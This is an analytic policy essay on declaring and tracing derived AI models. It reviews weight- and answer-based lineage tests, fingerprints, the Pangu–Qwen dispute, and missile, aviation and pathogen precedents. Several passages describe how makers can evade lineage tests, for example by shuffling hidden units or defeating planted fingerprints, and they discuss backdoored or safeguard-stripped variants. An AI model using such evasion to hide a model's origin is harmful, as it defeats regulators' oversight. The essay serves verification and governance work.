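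The hash can't be used to recognise variants, because fine-tuning changes the weights and changing even one weight produces a new hash. Storing the same model at lower precision also changes the hash, though it barely affects how the model behaves. Anyone who wanted to hide a copy from a hash check could alter one weight out of billions.

A hash can still prove that a company had particular weights by the day it filed the declaration. This is useful because most ancestry tests don't show which of two related models is the parent.

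### Comparing the weights

A model's finished weights retain traces of the random numbers it started from. Two models with different random starts are unlikely to match weight for weight, even if their developers used the same data. A fine-tuned variant's weights usually stay close to its parent's.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a statistical test:

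1. Take the same layer from both models. It contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own set of weights.
2. Pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, so that the paired units' weights are as similar as possible overall.
3. Check the positions of the pairs. In related models, the first unit tends to pair with the first and the second with the second. In unrelated models, the pairing is random, because the order of the units is arbitrary.
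4. Calculate how likely independent models would be to line up this well by chance (the p-value), and combine the results from all the layers.

The test covered 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter design, which made 210 pairs. It correctly identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values close to zero. In four comparisons between Llama 2 and unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88, which is what chance would produce.

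The test worked even after heavy retraining. One of the models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens than its ancestor, Llama 2. That is 37.5% of Llama 2's own training, which exceeds the European Commission's one-third threshold. On this evidence, the hypothetical Variant D, with 28% added, should also be traceable if its maker hasn't disguised it.

A variant is harder to trace if someone has disguised it. Shuffling a model's hidden units, for example, leaves its answers unchanged but makes the third step fail. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second test, which pairs the units twice, using two sets of weights that a shuffle has to rearrange in the same way. If the two pairings agree, the models are related. This test has no mathematical guarantee, but it gave the expected results on 141 unrelated pairs. It also identified a Llama 2 variant's layers after the researchers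 had replaced them, one at a time, with new layers trained from scratch.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, deal with shuffling in another way. For each layer, they multiply the weights that lead into the hidden units by the weights that lead out of them. The order of the units cancels out in the product. They then remove a component that all trained models of this type share, and compare what is left:

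lineage score = average over layers of the cosine similarity between the two models' remainders

A score of 1 means the remainders match perfectly, and unrelated models score about 0. In small language models with 30 million parameters, copies stored at lower precision averaged 0.999 and fine-tuned copies averaged 0.980. Among public models, CodeLlama, which was trained extensively after being derived from Llama 2, scored only 0.336 against its parent, but seven unrelated models scored below 0.001.

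The score can be attacked in other ways, though. In a small test network, lowering it to the level of unrelated models reduced performance by about 1.5%, and keeping it reliably below that level reduced performance by 12%. A determined maker might accept either loss.

### Error rates and family trees

*Spanner* (2026) compares several methods on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of models. The related pairs include models altered by reinforcement learning, continued pre-training and pruning (removing parts of a model). With false alarms limited to 1%, a method called AWM found every related pair and Spanner found 97%. An older method, HuRef, found 87%, and one that compares models' internal activity found 30%. AWM's developers assembled the pairs, which may have favoured their method.

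At a 1% false-alarm rate, an inspector who compared an unknown model with 1,000 unrelated declared models would get about ten false matches. Ninety unrelated pairs are too few to show that a method's false-alarm rate is much lower than 1%. Zhu and colleagues' first test is better in this respect, because an authority can require a p-value of one in a billion, but it works only on undisguised models with the same architecture.

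Neither Zhu and colleagues' tests nor Thakur and Khoury's score can establish which model came first. Horwitz and colleagues tried to work this out, as well as which models were related. They measured the distance between every pair of models' weights, since a parent and child are usually closest. They also counted extreme weights, which tend to become more common during general training and rarer during specialised fine-tuning. They then used an algorithm to find the family tree that best fitted both measures.

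When every model in a collection had been through the same kind of fine-tuning, the method correctly identified between 94% and 100% of the links, including which model was the parent. These were mostly image models, and the researchers had to specify whether each was at the general or the specialised stage. In a tree five generations deep, accuracy fell to 79%. For declared models, filing dates would often be a simpler way to tell which came first.

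### Comparing the answers

An inspector may be able to use a model only through its maker's website. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for such cases. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspected variant and the possible parent, and records how often the first tokens of their responses match. The tester also compares the variant with control models that are not its ancestors, because no fixed percentage of matches proves a relationship. The tester identifies the possible parent as the actual parent only if it matches the variant significantly more often than every control does.

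The test was tried on over 600 models with 30 million to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real, and it found 80–90% of the real ones. Using more prompts found more true parents but also more false ones, because the test matched unrelated models that gave similar answers. Accuracy also depended on the choice of controls. With only four random controls in the more varied of two collections, fewer than one in ten of the reported relationships were real.

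The same problem makes individual cases hard to settle. The company Writer has not named a base model for its Palmyra X5. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B each gave answers closer to the other's than to those of any other model compared, but adds that this doesn't prove that one came from the other. Writer's service also seems to add hidden text to each question, which could affect the answers.

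Nikolić and colleagues did not test makers who were trying to avoid detection, and *Stemma* (2026), a newer answer-based method, assumes that makers are not trying to avoid it. Such tests are therefore better for finding variants that honest makers have labelled badly than for catching deliberate evasion.

A parent model's developer can help inspectors trace variants by disclosing the order of the model's training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this order to test, with exact p-values, whether another model is independent of the parent. The developer might not have to disclose the full order, because the order of the Wikipedia articles alone could be enough to run the test. But the test requires either a lot of text from the suspected model or retraining several models.

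Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release, for instance by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. A variant may inherit this harmless backdoor. In *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026), a fingerprint of this general kind stayed almost completely readable after ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets. But *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) showed that a host who wants to hide a model's origin can evade ten published schemes while keeping the model useful. An inspector who finds a planted fingerprint has good evidence of the variant's parent, but can conclude little from not finding one.

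### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei had released Pangu as an open model a few days earlier. The group suspected "upcycling", in which a developer turns an ordinary dense model into a mixture-of-experts model and trains it further.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) set out the group's evidence in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*. They measured how widely the weights varied in four kinds of attention matrix in each layer, which gave four curves per model. Pangu's curves had an average correlation of 0.927 with Qwen's, while most pairs of models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. TMTPost (2025) reported that the accusers also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". According to ETO's *China's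 AI Action Plan* (2025), a former employee separately claimed that Pangu had reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab also said that it had followed the relevant standards when referencing other open-source work in its code (Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). The accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found that an archived copy remained.

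The correlation is a reason to investigate, but it is much weaker evidence than one of Zhu and colleagues' p-values. Each curve has only one point per layer, and smooth curves can correlate strongly without a common origin. The main comparison covered twelve models, too few to show how often unrelated models of similar design would score this high. Yoon and colleagues also found that a known upcycled model still resembled its parent, which supports their method. The copyright notice suggests that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, but developers often reuse code without reusing weights. Huawei's denial doesn't settle the matter either. Training logs and weights saved early in training would be far better evidence.

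Under some rules, it would hardly matter whether Pangu was derived from Qwen. According to Huawei's documents, Pangu was trained on 13 trillion tokens. If the accusers are right and the two models have similar numbers of active parameters, that training took more than a third of the compute used to train Qwen, unless Alibaba used more than 39 trillion tokens. Pangu would then probably count as a new model under the Commission's criterion whether or not it was derived from Qwen. Under a rule that let every variant inherit its parent's status, Pangu's status would depend on the disputed ancestry.

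### Merged, distilled and rebuilt models

In some cases, an inspector could know exactly how somebody made a model and still not know what to call its parent.

A merged model has at least two parents. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many existing methods test one pair of models at a time or pick only the most similar candidate, so they can miss the other parents. Thakur and Khoury's score falls when a model inherits only some of its layers from a parent, but it doesn't identify which layers were inherited.

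A student model trained from scratch on another model's answers has no parent in the sense these tests use. Thakur and Khoury's students scored 0.002, about the same as unrelated models, although they had learned to answer more like their teachers. Comparing answers may not identify the teacher either. DeepSeek trained existing Qwen and Llama models on answers from its R1 model. In *TokenPrint* (2026), four of these students gave the same first token as a model from the teacher's family on 77% to 85% of prompts, but two Qwen3 models matched it on 86%.

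These student models also show how a variant can inherit the wrong declaration. Their weights came from Qwen or Llama, so those models' declarations would cover them, even though any new skill came from training on DeepSeek's answers.

A pruned and retrained model is easier to trace. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B from parts of Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues could identify which of the larger model's layers it used. A developer can also enlarge a model by adding layers. *FNF* (2026) describes SOLAR-10.7B as Mistral-7B expanded from 32 layers to 48. *modelDNA* (2026), a tool for checking ancestry, is designed to give no verdict on SOLAR.

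A rebuilt model that can be traced to its parent may still be a different model, and a relative compute threshold is a poor way to decide. Suppose a developer prunes the hypothetical parent from 250 billion active parameters to 50 billion, then trains it on another 100 trillion tokens, as many as the parent had. This takes 3×10^25 FLOP, or 20% of the parent's compute, which is below the one-third threshold even though the smaller model has been through a second full training run.

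The table gives what each view implies for the three cases.

| View | Merged model | Student trained on a parent's answers | Pruned and retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants inherit the parent's status | It should take the stricter parent's status | A student trained from scratch inherits nothing and needs its own declaration | It inherits, although the parent's tests describe a larger model |
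| Enough added compute makes a variant new | The authority must know all the parents to avoid counting shared training twice | The teacher's training doesn't count | The threshold should allow for the smaller size |
| Changed behaviour makes a variant new | Inspectors compare it with every parent | Inspectors can compare it with the teacher, if they know which model that was | Inspectors compare it with the parent |
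| Every variant needs an entry | The entry names all the parents | The entry names the teacher and any starting weights | The entry names the parent and the parts removed or added |

The behavioural view depends least on knowing a model's ancestry, because an inspector who can't identify the parent can still test the model. But a full set of tests takes more resources than comparing the model with its parent.

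### Who should have to prove ancestry

Anyone who wants a parent model's declaration to cover a variant should have to show that the variant was made from that parent. The maker has the variant's weights and should have some record of the training. For an ordinary fine-tune of an open-weight model, an inspector could confirm the claim by comparing the two sets of weights, so this would not burden honest makers much. If the parent is closed, its developer would have to let inspectors make the comparison without releasing the weights. If nobody can confirm the claim, the variant should need its own full declaration.

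When an authority suspects that a company has hidden a parent, the authority should first have to produce a result from a test with a known error rate, preferably one run on the weights. The company can't easily prove that it didn't use any of thousands of models, and a rival could make accusations just to get at the company's secrets. Once the authority has a result, the company should have to answer with its training logs and early saved weights, so the agreement must require large developers to keep them. Thakur and Khoury warn that their score is not a legal determination and that people should weigh it alongside release records and other evidence.

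Such a dispute could last for months, so an agreement could borrow the Commission's rule that duties continue in the meantime. The company would declare the model as new and, if the authority's test was strong enough, follow any restriction on the suspected parent until the dispute ended.

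## How missile, aircraft and pathogen rules treat changed items

Governments were arguing about whether a changed item is new long before AI. Missile treaties used fixed thresholds to distinguish new missiles from modernised ones, much like the European Commission's one-third criterion. Aviation regulators decide which aircraft designs can share an approval, largely by letting changed designs inherit the original's approval. US rules on dangerous germs exempt weakened strains, but a strain loses its exemption if someone makes it dangerous again.

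### SALT II's 5% rule

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments said they would observe it. The treaty banned new types of intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) but allowed each side to test and deploy one new light type.

Under the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (text from the American Presidency Project), a missile was a new type if it differed from those that had flown by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in its fuel type (liquid or solid), or by more than 5% in length, largest diameter, launch weight or throw-weight. Throw-weight is roughly the load a missile can send towards its targets: the reentry vehicles that carry the warheads, the equipment that aims and releases them, and any decoys.

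Changes were measured against the original missile. If a country made a missile 4% longer three times in a row, the result would be about 12% longer than the original and count as new, even though no single change exceeded 5%. The Commission's guidelines leave open whether changes to an AI model are also measured against the original.

Each side could have one new type, and the negotiators accepted that its design would change during testing. They fixed its baseline at the 25th launch, or at the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, and later missiles had to stay within 5% of it. An AI agreement could similarly fix a parent model's baseline on the day of its release, so that nobody has to argue about the many earlier versions.

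They also allowed for changes that made a missile less dangerous. If a country removed some reentry vehicles, the loss of weight didn't make the missile new, even if it was more than 5%.

### The dispute over the SS-25

In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that the United States called the SS-24, and declared it as its one new type. In February 1983 it began testing another, the SS-25. The Soviet government said the SS-25 was a permitted modernisation of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s, but the US government said it was a second new type, which the treaty prohibited.

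Most of the argument was about throw-weight. According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the SS-25's throw-weight at 50% more than the SS-13's. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the older SS-13 and overestimated the newer SS-25. The errors would have had to be large to bring the difference down to 5%. For example, the SS-13's true throw-weight could have been 20% above the US estimate and the SS-25's 16% below it.

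The American figure also varied. Another press report, *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, said the administration believed that the SS-13 carried only half as much as the SS-25, which would make the increase 100%. Both figures are far above the 5% threshold, but the difference between them shows how rough the estimates were compared with that threshold.

The Soviet Union wouldn't disclose its missiles' specifications, so American analysts relied on observations of test flights and on telemetry, the performance data that a missile radios to the ground during a test. The Soviets were also encrypting much of that telemetry, and US officials told the Post that the encryption was heaviest on the SS-25.

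SALT II prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification, and US negotiators conceded that deciding when it did was a "judgment call". *SALT Shakers* explains that the rule was vague because both superpowers wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and because a more specific rule would have required the United States to reveal what its intelligence services could intercept.

The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985) also set out a fallback argument that the SS-25 violated SALT II even if it was an existing type of missile and so did not break the limit on new types. The treaty banned testing an existing type of single-warhead missile with a reentry vehicle that weighed less than half the missile's throw-weight, presumably because the spare capacity could later carry more warheads. The US government judged that the SS-25's reentry vehicle was too light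 to comply.

Some people in the United States were unconvinced. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the definition of a new type imprecise and reported that some analysts thought a loophole might allow the SS-25. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984) that most of the alleged violations were legal and technical issues at the fringes of the treaties, though it thought the Soviets were obviously exploiting ambiguities with the SS-25.

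SALT II provided for a joint commission where the two sides could raise questions about compliance, but nobody had the authority to settle the dispute. In October 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviet Union was deploying the missile and called this an "unquestionable violation" of its assurances, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Missile Violates Pact*. By the following June, Weinberger counted 72 of the missiles, and President Reagan had decided to exceed the treaty's numerical limits, citing Soviet noncompliance.

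A threshold set as a share of the parent model's compute could fail in the same way if the developer keeps the parent's compute figure secret. An AI agreement should have developers file that figure, with evidence, when they declare the parent, because nobody knows then which figure would help them in a later dispute.

### START I and New START

The next treaty, START I, signed in 1991, had looser thresholds and much better ways to check compliance. The table compares the SALT II definition with the one in the US State Department's *Definitions Annex*.

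| Feature | SALT II: new if it differs by | START I: new if it differs by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | Any amount | Any amount |
| Fuel (liquid or solid) | Any change | Any change |
| Length | More than 5% | 10% or more (whole missile without its front section, or first stage) |
| Diameter | More than 5% (largest) | 5% or more (first stage) |
| Launch weight | More than 5% | 10% or more |
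| Throw-weight | More than 5% | An increase of 21% or more, together with a change of 5% or more in first-stage length |

The throw-weight line looks like a compromise. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, the negotiator Edward Rowny says the Soviets refused to let throw-weight count at all, although he thought it the best measure of a missile's potential.

A separate START I rule limited growth in an existing type's throw-weight to 21%. Under that rule, a repeat of the SS-25 case would have been easier to decide, because a 50% increase would have been a breach unless the first stage had also changed length enough to make the missile a new type.

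START I also changed the incentives. SALT II usually prohibited new types, so a country wanted its missile to count as old. START I allowed new types but assigned each type a number of warheads, and a country could not test a missile with more than that number. A country might now want to call a missile new to escape the old limit. According to a US analysis of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, the definition was meant to require significant engineering and flight-testing before a missile could have "new type" status. Moving a land-based missile to a submarine, for instance, didn't make it new, so all the old restrictions still applied.

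An AI developer will want a variant to count as the same model if new models must be declared, but as a new model if the parent is under a halt or some other restriction. A single threshold can't serve well in both cases. START I's approach suggests that a variant should keep its parent's restrictions unless its developer can show that it is substantially different, even when a much smaller change is enough to require a new filing.

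START I also had a category between the same missile and a new one. A "variant" was a declared group of missiles within an existing type that inspectors could tell apart from the others. Under the treaty's notification rules, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a country announced a new variant and then exhibited it between 15 and 30 days later. This is close to the idea of declaring a fine-tuned model in a short entry that names its parent model.

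At exhibitions, a country showed the other side the features that set an item apart, and inspectors could look for those features on later visits. If a country declared a missile new because of its launch weight, the other side could have both the new and the existing missile weighed. START I banned encryption of telemetry from test flights, with limited exceptions, so inspectors no longer had to judge how much encryption was acceptable. An AI agreement should be equally clear about which training records a developer must keep and show.

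The two sides could still disagree about classification. Late in the negotiations, they differed over how one Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-23, released its warheads, which affected how to calculate its throw-weight. The United States accepted the Soviet figure as the missile's baseline but reserved the right to contest the same method for any later missile of similar design.

New START, in force from 2011, had no throw-weight limit, and its definition of a new type relied on stages, fuel, length and diameter. Inspectors can check most of these features without telemetry. But inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, Russia offered in September 2025 to keep observing the central limits for another year, but the United States did not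 respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Why models are harder to measure

The nearest equivalents in a model to a missile's length and diameter are its architecture and number of parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning changes neither. By those measures, all four invented variants would be identical to their parent, even the heavily retrained Variant D. Inspectors can measure how much the weights have changed, but they can't tell from that measurement what the model has learned.

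Missile treaties also benefited from the time it takes to build a missile. More than two and a half years passed between the SS-25's first test and Weinberger's announcement that it was being deployed. Test flights are hard to hide, and START I let inspectors watch the gates of certain missile factories around the clock. By contrast, someone can make Variant A in a few hours, without any test that outsiders would notice, and send a finished copy over the internet.

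The missile rules were simpler than anything proposed for AI in one respect, because they compared a missile with every type already on the list and inspectors never had to establish which one it had come from. The Soviet Union named the SS-13 as the SS-25's predecessor, but whether the SS-25 counted as a new type depended on how closely the two matched. An AI agreement could likewise avoid many disputes about ancestry by comparing a variant's test results with those of every declared model.

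### When a changed aircraft needs a new certificate

A type certificate is the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of an aircraft design. Under section 21.19 of the federal aviation regulations, a manufacturer that changes a design needs a new certificate if the change is "so extensive that a substantially complete investigation of compliance" is required. Otherwise it can apply to amend the old one.

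This test depends on how much of the earlier assessment is still usable, not on the size of the change as such. It is arguably the right test for a declared model too.

Section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, generally requires a changed aircraft to meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies for the amended certificate. Older standards can still apply in some cases, such as when the change isn't significant, for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer standards would be impractical. A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

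### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. False readings activated MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

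In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, examined the certification and found that the FAA had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The changed product rule focuses on what has changed and what the change affects, and the panel thought this made it too easy to miss how a new part interacts with old ones. The panel recommended evaluating every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

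The file also went out of date as the aircraft changed. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's test pilots knew of the change, but that key certification engineers said they did not. The EU's rule that a provider's own changes never make a new model carries the same risk, because it relies on the provider to keep the file up to date.

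Investigators for the House transportation committee found that Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as a small change. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training was needed. Any developer has a similar reason to play down a change if the changed product can inherit the original's approval. Requiring a new certificate might not have prevented the crashes, because Boeing could have described MCAS just as badly in a new application.

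Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept amended certificates but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can alter an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also required the FAA to revise the process for amended certificates so that reviewers consider the whole aircraft. Another provision would have stopped the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew-alerting systems after December 2022, but Congress exempted two more MAX models that were still awaiting approval at the deadline, in return for other safety improvements.

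The duty to disclose is the most useful part of the aviation system for AI, and it could extend to backdoors. The rest is harder to apply. The FAA deals with a few large manufacturers, who need its approval before an airliner can carry passengers, and Boeing's application for the MAX took about five years. Unlike an AI model, a 737 can't be copied at home. When the MAX's danger became clear, regulators grounded the entire fleet, and US airlines couldn't fly it for 20 months. No authority can stop the use of a model in this way once people have downloaded it.

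### Weakened strains of dangerous germs

US laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents, must register with the government and follow strict security rules. Anyone can ask for an exclusion for a weakened strain by submitting scientific evidence. If the government decides the strain doesn't pose a severe threat, it publishes the exclusion, and laboratories can work with it without following the select agent rules.

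The Sterne strain of anthrax, long used in animal vaccines, is one example. It lacks pXO2, a plasmid (a piece of DNA) that fully virulent anthrax needs to build a protective capsule. The same exclusion covers every copy of the strain, however much of it a laboratory grows.

Under the Department of Health and Human Services' regulation, an excluded strain becomes a select agent again if it undergoes "any manipulation that restores or enhances its virulence". The regulation sets no minimum size for the manipulation, and the duties fall on whoever has the manipulated strain.

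Under the same rule for AI, a variant would share its parent's clearance until someone removed its safeguards or increased its dangerous abilities. Variant A would lose the clearance for the first reason and Variant B for the second. Variant C's status is less certain because planting a backdoor doesn't restore anything the parent had lost, so the rule would need to cover hidden behaviour separately.

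The Sterne strain lacks the genes for its capsule, and someone would have to get them from elsewhere. But a model that refuses usually still has the dangerous knowledge, so it is more like a virulent strain in a locked box. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are a closer match for Sterne because they never learned the dangerous biology. An authority could reasonably grant an exclusion to an open-weight model that lacks such knowledge, if the tests supported it, but not to one that only refuses.

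The anthrax rules also address a risk similar to that of merging models. Pasteur, another weakened strain, has the plasmid that Sterne lacks but is missing the one Sterne has. Regulators have kept Pasteur on the list, partly because someone could combine the two strains to recreate fully virulent anthrax. An authority that reviewed AI variants one at a time could miss the risk of merging two of them, such as a model with strong biology skills that refuses harmful requests and a variant with weak skills that doesn't refuse them.

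Of the three precedents, pathogens are the most like software in how easily they can be copied, because anyone with a live sample can grow more. But a sample has to travel physically, and restoring virulence takes a laboratory and skilled staff. Most people who could do it work for institutions that could lose their licences, which gives them a reason to report that an exclusion has lapsed. A hobbyist who strips the safeguards from downloaded weights has no such reason.

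Checking for a lapse is easier with models, though. Measuring virulence usually requires infecting animals and waiting for the results, whereas a company that sells fine-tuning could repeat a refusal test within minutes every time a customer's model changes.

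## Who must declare a variant, and whether laboratory copies count

Any of four parties could declare a variant: the company that sells the fine-tuning, the customer who makes the variant, the website that hosts the weights, or the government of the country where the work took place. The company can test every variant its customers make, but only the customer knows what a variant is for.

If the agreement is a treaty, governments will have to file declarations, because treaties bind states. Under START I, for example, governments rather than missile factories sent the notifications. But a government can declare only the variants it knows about, so each country's law must still say who reports them to the government.

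### Providers, modifiers and hosts

EU guidance gives the main duties to whoever puts a model on the market under their own name. If one company pays another to develop a model and then sells it, the European Commission counts the seller as the provider. If a company uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face, the company, not the site, is the provider.

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if the change is significant, which the Commission judges mainly by the one-third compute criterion. Below that threshold, usually neither the modifier nor the parent model's developer has to tell the Commission that the variant exists.

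### Fine-tuning through a company's interface

The modifier is less obvious when a customer sends training examples to a developer's fine-tuning service, because the customer chooses the data but the developer runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The European Commission says in a footnote that such cases need individual assessment and that who controls the weights may be an important factor.

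The footnote gives no reason, but whoever controls the weights is usually the only one who can do much about the variant. The developer can add safeguards, stop running the variant, protect it from theft and show it to an inspector, while the customer can do little more than send it questions.

If the developer counts as the modifier, the variant is part of the parent's lifecycle, however small the change, and the developer must keep it in its risk assessment. If the customer counts as the modifier, the one-third criterion applies, and hardly any customer will exceed it. The developer could therefore remain responsible for a Variant B made through an interface, or no one could be responsible for it.

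An agreement could avoid disputes over who must declare a variant by requiring developers to declare every variant whose weights they hold. The customer would supply the variant's purpose and a description of the data, and the developer already has the rest of the information.

### Three ways to assign the duty

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Williams, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, compares three approaches. It covers regulation in the EU and UK, not treaties, and deals with reducing risk in general, so filing is only a small part of the discussion.

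One approach is to regulate those who modify models directly. An authority could then act against the maker of a dangerous variant without going through the parent model's developer, and honest modifiers would know their legal duties. Even if modifiers only had to register, the authority would learn who modifies models and how.

But this would bring in a large and varied group. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows some modifications, grew from over 1,000 client organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of the year. Williams and colleagues expect the costs to fall hardest on small companies, some of which might leave the market or ignore the rules. Modifiers may also know too little about the parent model to judge how their changes have affected it.

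The law could instead make the developer of the parent model reduce the risks of modification. The developer might have to vet customers, watch for fine-tuning on weapons data, or leave a safety margin in its assessment for changes others are likely to make. Many developers say they already do some of this, and an authority would deal with a few well-resourced companies. But the authority might have no power over a modifier who got past the developer's checks. Developers might also protect themselves by forbidding harmless changes or keeping customers' records for long periods. Many of these measures are impractical for open-weight models.

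If the rules covered only the main company, it could also evade them by setting up a subsidiary to do the prohibited fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues suggest placing responsibility on whoever has economic authority over the work. The EU guidance needs a similar safeguard, because a developer would gain if its subsidiary counted as an outside modifier, whose small changes trigger no duties.

The last approach adds no new regulation. Governments would publish voluntary guidance or clarify how tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness, applies to modifiers. Guidance needs no legislation and lets governments test requirements before making them compulsory. Tort law can deal with dangers nobody listed in advance. But people who mean harm will ignore guidance, and a victim may struggle to prove that a modification caused the harm. Neither makes anyone declare a variant,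 so an agreement could use them only alongside one of the other approaches.

Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and duties on developers, and add duties for some modifiers if evidence of harm justified it. They noted in 2025 that verifiable examples of harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce". Under the duties they sketch, a modifier would have to register if the parent model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly altered the model's safeguards in a significant way or had other reasons to think the risk might now be unacceptable. The modifier would then have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it, for example by keeping the variant in a restricted environment.

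Variant A's maker would have to register because of the missing safeguards, unless the parent's developer had shown that the model was safe enough without them. Variant B's maker would have to register because of the large gain in hacking skill. A company that weakened its model's safeguards by accident would not have to register, at least until it found out. This rule fits the evidence on fine-tunes that use little compute better than a compute threshold does, but it relies on modifiers to judge their own work honestly.

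### Open weights and anonymous modifiers

Duties are no use against somebody the authority can't find, such as a person who uploads a stripped open-weight model under a false name.

The host may then be the only party an authority can identify. An agreement could require hosts to refuse any known variant of a declared model unless the uploader includes a short entry naming the parent. This would go beyond the EU guidance, but collecting an entry is a much lighter duty than those a provider has. People could still share files directly or use a host in a country outside the agreement.

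An agreement could also cover anonymous variants once a business starts to use them. The European Commission has a comparable rule for models whose developers have clearly excluded the EU market. If another company builds such a model into a product and sells that product in the EU, the company becomes the model's provider. An agreement could similarly require the first identifiable company that offers an anonymous variant as a service to declare it.

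The table sets out who is responsible in each case.

| How the variant came about | Responsible under EU guidance | Who could file under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes its own model or hires someone to do it | The developer | The developer |
| A customer uses the developer's fine-tuning service | Depends on the case, including who controls the weights | The developer, with information from the customer |
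| A known company changes downloaded weights | The company, if the change is significant | The company |
| An anonymous person publishes a variant | The uploader, if the change is significant | The host, or the first identifiable company to offer the variant |
| An anonymous person keeps a variant private | Nobody, in practice | Nobody, so the parent's file has to cover the risk |

### When EU duties begin

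Many variants with safeguards removed or backdoors added never leave the laboratory. The EU's duties for general-purpose models mostly depend on "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

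Some duties start earlier for a model intended for the market. Its provider should estimate the training compute before the large pre-training run, and may have to notify the Commission at that point. Under the EU code of practice, companies should also assess risks during development.

The detailed report on each model is due only when the company places it on the market. Kwon and Casper (2026) conclude in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that EU regulators would mainly see a company's general safety framework, not the test results, for a model used only inside the company. This can last for months even if the company later releases the model. OpenAI, for instance, had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it.

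Laboratory copies of a marketed model may be better covered than copies of an unreleased one. A developer's own stripped copy of a marketed model arguably belongs in that model's file, but an unreleased model may have no file.

### Internal use and the research exclusion

The European Commission counts some internal use of a model as placing it on the market. Its example is a model used for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own model and used it to decide who gets a loan would be a fairly clear case.

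An AI company's use of Variant A for testing is much less clear. The company could say that the variant is only a measuring tool and that customers never depend on it. A critic could reply that the measurements are essential because the company can't responsibly sell the parent without them. The guidelines don't define "essential".

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) describes another way the Act might reach internal models. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service, including for its own use in the EU. One of its recitals says that if a provider builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. A model usually needs tools and an interface before it can do much work, so under this argument the Act would cover most models in serious internal use.

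The main objection is that the Act refers to putting *systems* into service but only to placing *models* on the market, so its drafters may have meant to leave internal models out. Pistillo replies that, on that reading, the Act would cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its most capable internal models.

The Act also has two exclusions for research. One covers models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The other covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Pistillo reads the first narrowly, because the word "sole" rules out a model that also has another purpose, and a recital contrasts scientific research with research aimed at products. But the Act doesn't define scientific research, and a recital of the EU's data protection law gives the term a broad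 meaning that includes privately funded work and technological development.

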